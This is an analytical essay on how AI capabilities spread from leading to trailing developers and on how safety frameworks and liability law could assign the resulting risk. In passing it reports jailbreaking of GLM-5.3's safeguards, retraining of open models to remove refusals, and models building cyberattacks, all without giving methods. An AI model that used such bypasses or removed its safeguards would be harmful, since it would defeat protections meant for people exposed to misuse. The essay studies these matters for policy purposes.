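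Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. In June, she dismissed the revised complaint for good, as Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports. xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

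Judge Lin dismissed xAI's lawsuit before trial because she decided that its claims, even if true, were not enough to hold OpenAI liable. xAI therefore never reached the stage of having to prove its case, although some coverage, such as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), said that it had failed to do so. The ruling does not establish that the engineers took nothing, and it leaves open whether Li himself broke the law.

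While working at Google, the engineer Linwei Ding uploaded confidential documents about its AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account. He was also building ties with Chinese technology companies at the time. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors had to show that he took the secrets and meant to benefit China, but they did not have to show that a Chinese developer had used them to build a better model.

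Company records can show when someone copied files, as they did in Ding's case, but not what a researcher remembers. Public cases therefore provide more evidence about stolen documents than about know-how, which may well be the larger spillover.

### California's ban on non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since 1872. An OpenAI researcher can therefore resign on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, but must still keep OpenAI's trade secrets confidential.

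Some American states let an employer block a former employee from taking a new job if the work would inevitably require the employer's secrets. California does not. Federal trade-secret law also bars courts from restricting someone's new job merely because of what the person knows.

Many legal scholars credit California's ban on non-competes with part of Silicon Valley's success, though local culture and business practices probably helped too. There is some evidence that tighter rules harm innovation. Hsu, Barankay and Contigiani (2018) found this effect when they compared inventors in states that adopted the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, which gives employers stronger protection, with inventors elsewhere.

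The rules differ in other countries. Chinese employers, for instance, can bar senior technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years if they pay compensation. Such a delay could matter in AI, where a secret may lose much of its value within months. The same restriction would also delay a safety researcher who wanted to move to a more careful company.

### Who answers for a resignation

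It would be hard to justify holding a company responsible for the risk that follows when an employee lawfully resigns. In California, the company can't forbid the move. It also doesn't choose the new employer, which decides what the researcher works on and how the resulting model is protected.

A charge would also create bad incentives. Companies that train many researchers would pay the most, and they might hire fewer beginners or press people to stay. Employees who thought their company was reckless might find it harder to leave. If OpenAI had faced a charge for everything Anthropic later built, it would have had a strong reason to obstruct a group that wanted to do more safety work.

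The opposing argument is that a company controls what each employee knows, even though it can't control who leaves. It can divide a sensitive project among teams, restrict access to the complete method and log large downloads. Suppose 50 people know a dangerous technique and each independently has a 10% chance of joining a competitor in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 99.5%. If only five people know it, the chance falls to 41%. On this view, the company is responsible for telling 50 people when five would have been enough, not for the resignation itself.

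Friends often leave together, as Anthropic's founders did, so the real figures would differ. A small group can also take the whole secret with it. Compartmentalisation can also reduce safety, because researchers who see only one part of a project are less likely to notice that the whole is dangerous. Tacit knowledge is hard to compartmentalise because people learn it by working closely with colleagues.

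The argument is therefore strongest for specific secrets that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as a method for getting a model to design a pathogen. A company can reasonably limit those to a few people. It has much less control over the general skill of training large models, which nearly every capable researcher it employs will eventually learn.

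## What the gap between leaders and followers can and cannot show

The capability lag is the time a follower's model takes to match a leading one. It is hard to interpret because it reflects every spillover channel at once, along with the follower's own chips, data and ideas.

### How to compute a lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Eight months later, on 7 April 2026, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) roughly matched it with GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94.

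But GPT-5's level remained the frontier until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153. In April, Z.ai matched the level the leaders had been at less than five months earlier. Epoch AI measures lags in this way. For each day, it finds the last date on which the leading model scored no higher than that day's best follower, and then it averages the daily gaps.

The length of the gap depends on whether nearly equal scores count as a match. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models treats scores within one point of each other as equal, which puts GLM-5.1 less than five months behind. If GLM-5.1 had to score strictly higher than the older model it was compared with, it would be eight months behind, because it fell 0.06 points short. That difference is too small to be meaningful, since the margin of error on GLM-5.1's score runs from 147.6 to 157.1.

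scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's models and compare the lines. This avoids the jumps but can hide a sudden change of pace. A line also converts points into time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so a gap of 8 points is worth about seven months. At the 6 points a year by which models without reasoning improved, the same gap would be worth 16 months.

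### The gap since 2023

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

Later estimates use different methods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own evaluations, while Interconnects and the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* give rougher judgements.

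| Followers | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January – May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3–5 months | Interconnects |
| Chinese models | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware |

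Part of the disagreement about early 2026 comes from Epoch AI's generous matching rule, which counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. The average gap in that period was 8 points, or about seven months on the trend line, which is much closer to CAISI's figure.

Opinion about the gap swung sharply later in the year. In July, K3 beat the leading American models in a front-end coding test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with reassuring estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis,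 while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The three results come from different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index's methods, so they don't form a trend.

### Why compute may matter most

Epoch AI thinks compute is the main factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To close such a gap, a follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader. An idea that makes both twice as efficient leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

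New ideas don't clearly favour followers. A shortage of chips may push followers towards risky but efficient designs. However, leaders can run more experiments, and some inventions, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Leaders and followers also copy each other. Distillation does favour followers, but it probably saves too little compute to close a tenfold gap.

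Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a fairly steady compute gap. The evidence is thin, because companies' total compute budgets are mostly unknown and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. Secrecy could also widen the lag. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that followers would catch up much more slowly if leaders kept their improvements to themselves, though in its model followers still catch up eventually as long as the industry shares some progress.

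### Dividing performance into compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ C + δₜ + νⱼ + ε

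Here y is a model's score after correcting for guesses, and C is its training compute. δₜ is the advantage shared by all models released in period t, νⱼ is the advantage shared by all models from developer j (its "secret sauce"), and ε is whatever is particular to one model. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

The other terms can be converted into equivalent amounts of compute. For models released from July 2024 onwards, δₜ was 0.69 higher than for those released before October 2023. That difference has the same effect as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

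Compute explained 32% of the differences between the models' scores, and factors specific to each model explained 47%. The developer explained most of the remaining 21%, and shared progress explained only a little.

Compute contributed most to the gains at the frontier. The top score rose from 30% with Llama 2 in 2023 to 85% with GPT-4.5 in 2025, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Measured on the scale of the equation's left-hand side, compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's secret sauce added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. Methods mattered more for small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and secret sauce contributing about equally.

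This supports Epoch AI's view of compute, but it doesn't measure spillovers. The equation would show the same shared progress whether rivals had copied one company's invention, discovered it independently or bought better data from the same supplier.

Mertens and colleagues also count teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so a follower that distils a rival's model can seem to have an advantage of its own. By their estimate, Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, but Microsoft trained its early Phi models partly on textbooks written by an OpenAI model.

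The results are least certain for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers was about tenfold, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no advantage. The compute figures for its largest models were estimates by outsiders, and the study left out reasoning models.

### Three explanations for the same lag

A steady lag can arise without any spillovers. Suppose every developer's effective compute (its chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them) grows fifteenfold a year, and a follower has a tenth of the leader's. The follower reaches the leader's present level after log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient, the lag falls to about five months.

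An observed lag of seven months would then suggest that something had cut the tenfold gap to about fivefold, which could be distillation or good engineering. If effective compute grew fiftyfold a year instead, the tenfold gap would produce a seven-month lag without any help from the leader. Nobody knows the growth rate precisely enough to rule out either case.

| Explanation | Why followers stay months behind | Originator's contribution to followers' risk | What would support it |
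|---|---|---|---|
| Strong spillovers | They start copying when a new model appears | Possibly large | The lag grows when leaders restrict access |
| Independent discovery | They use the same public science with fewer chips | Little | The lag stays the same when leaders restrict access |
| Common suppliers | They get the same chips and data later, or get less | Little | The lag changes with supplies of chips and data |

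AI Under Heaven describes Chinese equivalents arriving roughly four to six months after an American company launches a model with new abilities. Strong spillovers would produce this delay, but it would also occur if everyone were working on the same problems and the company with the most chips usually finished first. Even if followers made their discoveries independently of today's leader, they would still be drawing on earlier shared research, such as the transformer, which Google published. In that case, today's leader may not be responsible for the followers' progress, but the originators of that research may still bear some responsibility.

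There is also good evidence that developers share inputs. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese and American developers largely pre-train on the same, mostly Western, internet text, and that Chinese developers also buy specialised training data. If a supplier sold the same dangerous biology data to two developers, their models could gain the same dangerous skill without either learning from the other. A regulator would then have more reason to look at the supplier than at the leading developer.

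These explanations can all be partly true, and the lag cannot show how much each contributes. The lag also doesn't measure how far the leader brought the danger forward. If a follower took seven months to match a leader but would have needed two years alone, the leader saved it 17 months. If it would have needed only eight months alone, the leader saved it one month.

### Two imperfect tests

Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, but Anthropic offered it only to trusted defenders in April 2026, so a rival couldn't simply buy its outputs. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's open model could also build complete attacks. The restriction gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but a follower still developed a similar ability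 within months. So Z.ai probably didn't need much of Mythos Preview's output.

It may still have needed help from other American models. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in the same month. GPT-5.5 was on general sale, and US agencies say that Z.ai collected its outputs. Every rival also learned from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible.

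GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up, either. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, so an open model would have needed about a year to match it at the usual pace. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that is right, the usual lag had barely changed, and Fasano and colleagues were describing a similar kind of ability rather than an equal level of it.

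The other test began in the autumn, when American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. If followers depended heavily on American outputs, their lag should grow. Tom's Hardware reports that it may be growing, from an estimated three to six months in September towards nine months. But the Commerce Department was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. A longer lag could therefore reflect less access to American outputs, less access to chips, or both.

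Comparing followers might separate the effect of losing compute from the effect of new defences against distillation. ByteDance has banned distillation from closed models since 2023, so the defences should affect it less. Suppose its lag grows from six months to eight, while the lag of companies that relied on American outputs grows from six to ten. If they all lost similar amounts of compute, the extra two months would be a rough estimate of how much distillation had helped the others. ByteDance's greater resources would still make the comparison imperfect.

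### What the measurements miss

Developers can raise a model's benchmark scores without making it much better in general. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that companies across much of the industry routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. If followers do this more than leaders, the measured lag is shorter than the real one. Epoch AI suspects that it is, because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests that developers can't prepare for.

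Unreleased models also make a follower's lag look shorter than it is. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025, so measuring from the release date shortens the apparent lag by almost four months. Some models, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2, never go on sale. An attribution based on public models would understate how far ahead the leader was and how much knowledge its staff might carry to a competitor.

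General scores are also a poor guide to dangerous abilities. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks and found it about four months behind the closed frontier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured cyber lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed, but AISI warns against using these tests to draw conclusions about other dangerous fields.

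Followers may even be ahead in one narrow skill, finding security flaws in web applications. The Israeli company A Security built new applications with hidden flaws, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and matched or beat all five American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no Anthropic models, and it ran every model inside A Security's own system of four agents. Still, it is hard to explain a follower's lead over those five models by simple copying.

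A model can lag in capability without lagging in risk, because safeguards and prices also differ. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's. In AISI's network attack test, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

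## How safety policies and liability law assign shared risk

When a trailing developer offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, the leading company must decide whether its own safeguards are still worth keeping. Several companies have rules for this decision in their safety frameworks, the voluntary policies that set out how much protection a model needs as it becomes more capable. Courts have long dealt with a related problem, in which several people contribute to one injury and each blames the others.

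### What a competitor's model can change

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of them considered competitors' models when judging their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Most of these clauses were recent. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would have to consult the government. A year later, it extended the exception to cases where a competitor created serious risk because it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had no competitor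 clause in its first framework but added one in April 2025.

| Company and version | What a competitor's model can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether Anthropic goes ahead when AI risk across the industry is high | It must report how it compares with competitors, and its board must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires for a dangerous ability | It must rigorously confirm the facts, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor |
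| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | How securely it protects a model | Publicly available models with similar abilities must have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the "critical" risk threshold | It does so only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |

Meta's threshold is a but-for test applied to one model. If two companies release models that each make the same attack possible, neither model is critical on a literal reading. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

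In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September, but still argued that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry uses them.

Comparisons with competitors are unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Under an AI company's competitor clause, the comparison may instead be with the least careful developer.

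### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Apart from the competitor clause, this limited the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever anyone else did.

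Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The policy now separately lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do and the measures the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures if other developers do not.

The lists differ most for AI that could replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The industry list says a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list promises ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work, systematic tests of its models and published risk reports. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument required by the industry list.

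Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best course depends on what the others do. If one developer paused to improve safety while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would be unable to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

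Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons for the rewrite. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had been slow to act. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND had concluded that stopping top-priority attacks by the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

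Anthropic's collective-action argument for continuing development depends partly on how much other companies learn from it. If they would advance just as fast without Anthropic, it would lose its lead by pausing and the world would gain little time. If they rely heavily on its outputs and discoveries, a pause would slow them too. The argument is therefore weakest when spillovers are strong, which is also when Anthropic's advances add most to the risk from other companies.

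The new policy does impose duties on Anthropic when it relies on marginal risk. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to what competitors' models already do. If it judges that AI risk across the industry is high and partly justifies going ahead by comparison with others, it has to report:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards;
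- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. These duties are more detailed than those in version 2.2, but Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high enough to trigger them.

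The policy also includes commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, though it can end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

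### How Anthropic's risk reports treat acceleration

Anthropic addressed capability spillovers in its February 2026 risk report, under the heading "acceleration dynamics". It acknowledged that its models might help other developers advance faster. They could distil the models, obtain leaked information or learn how to improve their own models by studying Claude. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract investment to the industry, and its large orders could lead suppliers to produce more chips. Anthropic might therefore be helping others build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards, even if it kept the direct risks from its own models low.

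The report did not estimate the size of this effect, and Anthropic was unsure whether faster AI development is harmful overall. Faster development gives governments less time to respond and researchers less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and very advanced AI might arrive while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals.

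The point about democracies applies only to some spillovers. If Anthropic's work speeds up American developers, it may help preserve their lead, but if Chinese companies distil Claude, that lead shrinks. A company would need to know who gains from its advances before it could count acceleration as a benefit to democracies.

Anthropic concluded that the risks it had assessed were low, with acceleration as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat", and that its continued work would do society more good than harm. The benefits it counted included safety methods that other developers had adopted or could adopt, such as tools for testing models and Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles. Anthropic could name these methods because it had published them, whereas followers often hide what they have learned from Claude. But a company that lists its safety spillovers and leaves its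 capability spillovers as an unmeasured caveat may underestimate the harm it does.

The report's conclusions about more direct risks were also open to doubt. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

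Anthropic discussed acceleration again in its August report. According to thezvi's summary, it added that other developers violate its terms by using Claude in their own AI development, and that knowledge from its internal research spreads. Thezvi thinks the report missed another effect, that competitors push harder when they fall behind, and believes this has had a large influence on OpenAI.

If a company considered acceleration a serious harm, it might withhold a model for that reason alone. Anthropic has given other reasons for withholding Mythos. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), it said the model was too dangerous for general release, then announced in May that better safeguards would let it release models with comparable cybersecurity skills to all customers. Such safeguards can stop a customer from using the model to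 plan an attack, but they do much less to stop a follower from buying answers to ordinary programming questions and training its own model on them.

Anthropic also has no plans to release its internal Model 2, which it described to Axios as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). thezvi suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might worry about accelerating others, but the company's statement gave none of these reasons. Model 2's abilities may still spread, because Anthropic's staff use it heavily to generate data. If that data helps train a model that Anthropic later sells, followers could learn from that model.

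### Objections to comparing risk with competitors

Williams and colleagues understand why a company might want a competitor clause. Safeguards take time and money, and they do little good if anyone can easily get the same help from a less careful competitor. Strict safeguards can also drive legitimate users away, as when Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model because closed models refused to analyse an attack. But a company has to establish three facts before it lowers its safeguards, and its framework does not explain how it would do so.

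The company must show that the competitor's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. Companies find this difficult even with their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection, it had not yet determined whether the model needed that protection. A company that relies on a competitor's announcements may overestimate the model's abilities if the competitor has exaggerated them.

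The company must also show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. This is hard because developers keep some safeguards secret, and different methods can protect a model equally well. Open-weight models are easier to check. Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3's refusals directly, but they could not directly test the monitoring behind a competitor's closed model.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that this condition usually holds for misuse. A criminal may, for example, try a famous model first or struggle to run an open one on their own hardware.

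Even with perfect information, competitor clauses could weaken safety across the industry. One careless developer could give all the others a reason to lower their safeguards, a dynamic Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Risk could also build up in small steps. If six companies in turn each accept a change that raises total risk by 5%, the total rises by 34%. If they all do it again, total risk will be 80% higher than at the start.

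OpenAI's clause addresses part of the problem by requiring the company to stay more protective than the competitor it cites, but the required level of protection still falls when the competitor's does. Anthropic's rewritten policy, published four months after the GovAI critique, requires more disclosure and higher-level approval. But Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report on a model that crosses the company's automated-research threshold leaves out significant information.

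### A discount without a matching charge

Competitor clauses let a company discount its risk because other dangerous models exist. None of the clauses Williams and colleagues quote requires a company to count the risk it adds by making competitors more capable.

In the earlier two-firm example, A's own models carried a risk of 0.4%, and A's advance raised B's risk from 0.3% to 0.9%. Suppose A cites B's poorly protected model as a reason to relax its own safeguards, which raises A's risk to 0.6%. Measured against the models already available, A has added only 0.2 percentage points. But the total risk is now 1.5% and would be 0.3% without A, so A's but-for contribution is 1.2 points, six times the figure A would use to justify its decision.

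The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition of marginal risk allows for a fairer comparison. But the analysis the policy requires covers how competitors' models compare with Anthropic's, not how those models became so capable.

Spillovers can even release Anthropic from a commitment. If Anthropic had a clear lead in automated AI research, it would have to delay until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained. If a competitor then caught up by distilling Claude, Anthropic would no longer have to wait. It probably wouldn't welcome this, since it has strong commercial reasons to prevent distillation. Still, under the policy, losing the lead through poor protection has the same effect as losing it to a competitor's independent work.

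Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to protect models under its basic security standard from distillation. The company removed the commitment because those models were not yet dangerous enough to require it. That made sense for the direct risk from each model, but other developers could still learn general skills from the models and later build something more dangerous.

A company could correct part of the imbalance by excluding from its baseline any competitor's model that it believes was distilled from its own. Under this rule, Anthropic could not cite a MiniMax model to justify weaker safeguards after accusing MiniMax of collecting 13 million exchanges. Nobody would have to measure how much MiniMax had learned. But the rule would discourage companies from searching thoroughly for distillation, so an outside reviewer would also need to see their records.

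### How courts handle several causes

A victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Courts generally begin with the but-for test of causation, which more than one defendant can meet. If the attack by C's customer needed A's advance, B's open weights and C's unrestricted service, all three firms were but-for causes.

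The test fails when several causes are each sufficient to produce the harm, as in the example of the five asbestos mines. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that a railway was accused of starting had merged with other fires before destroying the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's highest court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material factor, even if the other fires would have done the same damage. By similar reasoning, a developer might not escape liability just because a criminal could have used another company's model.

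Williams and colleagues warn that competitor clauses could add to a company's legal risk. If a company recognises a danger, adopts a safeguard and later drops it because of a competitor, it can hardly claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. A risk report that discusses acceleration might similarly be evidence that the company expected others to learn from its models. The law could therefore discourage companies from being candid about spillovers.

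Defendants may also argue that someone else's intervening act broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. Here, C removed the refusals after B released the model and before the attack. But courts are less likely to excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because someone might act that way. Since people routinely retrain open models to remove refusals, B would struggle to argue that C's decision was unforeseeable. A has a stronger defence, because B broke A's terms and then chose to publish the weights.

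When several defendants are liable, a court must decide who pays. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim goes without that share if a defendant cannot pay. California uses the joint rule for financial losses in most negligence cases and the several rule for harms such as pain and suffering.

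British courts and Parliament have disagreed over this choice. In 2002, the House of Lords let workers with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, claim against any employer that had carelessly exposed them, although nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006, it ruled that each employer owed only a share based on the risk it had created. Within three months, Parliament reversed that ruling for mesothelioma, letting victims again collect full compensation from one employer.

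Market-share liability deals with uncertainty about which company caused a harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff had developed tumours after her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify the one responsible. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took.

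A court could use a similar rule if an attacker used one of several open models and investigators could not tell which. If B's model had 60% of the downloads and another developer's had 40%, B would pay 60% of the damages and the other developer 40%. But manufacturers made DES to the same formula, while AI models differ in how dangerous they are. If B had filtered its training data so well that each download of its model was a tenth as likely to lead to an attack as a download of the other model, B's share of the risk would be about 13%. Market share also doesn't help divide responsibility among A, B and C, because they did different things at different stages.

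### Five rules for the three firms

These policies and doctrines suggest several ways to assign the risk created by the chain from A through B to C, but no rule suits every channel.

| Rule | Channel where it works best | Channel where it works worst |
|---|---|---|
| The originator pays | Deliberately released weights | People changing jobs |
| The last actor pays | Published methods | Openly released weights |
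| Each firm pays its marginal share | Distillation | Weights, when similar models are available |
| All are jointly liable | Weights, when the last actor cannot pay | Published methods |
| One limit covers everyone | People and published methods | Any channel that leads outside the scheme |

**The originator pays.** This rule suits B's release of its weights. B developed the model that C modified, chose to publish the weights, and could have filtered the training data first. Making B pay would give it a reason to filter the data. The rule also works when a regulator can't reach the follower, because the originator may be the only firm the regulator can influence.

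For published methods, the rule would make liability much too broad. Google published the transformer, so it might have to answer for harm done with almost any modern language model. A firm would also have to pay when its researchers lawfully resigned and used their experience elsewhere. For distillation, the rule would give A a reason to screen its customers more carefully, but if A paid for everything, B and C would have little reason to take care.

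One rule holds the last actor liable, which makes C responsible for removing the refusals and offering the model without monitoring. C knew its customers best and was in the best position to stop the attack. The rule also suits cases where a firm uses a published method or hires a researcher, because the firm still has to make many decisions about training and safeguards.

With open weights, however, the last actor may be an anonymous user with no money. Even a company can lose only what it owns. If C is worth $50 million, it loses the same amount whether it causes $50 million or $50 billion of damage, so greater liability gives it no further reason to be careful. The rule would also let B ignore a danger it could have reduced before anyone downloaded the model.

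**Each firm pays its marginal share**, meaning the difference that its own contribution made. This is most practical for distillation, because an investigator with access to B's records could train small models with and without A's outputs and compare them. The result would be rough, but better than counting exchanges. With published methods or new employees, the investigator would have to estimate how soon B would have had the same ideas without A.

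Under a strict but-for test, hardly any company pays when several have posted equally dangerous models, because the harm would probably have happened without any one of them. This is the test's main failure, and it also arose with two originators. If the regulator instead charges only the first company to release such a model, every company has a reason to wait for another to go first.

**All are jointly liable.** This rule helps victims most. Suppose the attack causes $10 billion in damage, and a court assigns 10% of the fault to A, 50% to B and 40% to C. If C is bankrupt and B is in a country where the victims cannot collect, several liability would give them only A's $1 billion. Under joint liability, they could collect the full $10 billion from A, if A had the money.

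A would then pay ten times its share of the fault. It might respond by selling its models only to customers it had carefully checked, which would reduce distillation but also exclude many small companies and researchers. The result would be even harsher for researchers who publish methods, because they might be the only people the court could reach. Courts could avoid this by requiring proof of carelessness, so ordinary publication would not create liability.

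Under a shared limit, a regulator caps the total risk from all developers without tracing how each capability spread. This suits capabilities that spread through published methods and staff moves, which are the hardest to trace. It also fits Anthropic's argument that society should care about total risk. On Anthropic's industry list, developers that follow a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

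Under a common limit on total risk, an originator may still have to offset spillovers to outsiders. Suppose the limit is 1%, A is the only firm in the scheme and B is outside it. A's own risk is 0.4% and B's is 0.3%. If A's advance raises B's risk to 0.9%, A must cut its own risk to 0.1%. A therefore has a strong reason to stop its advance from reaching B.

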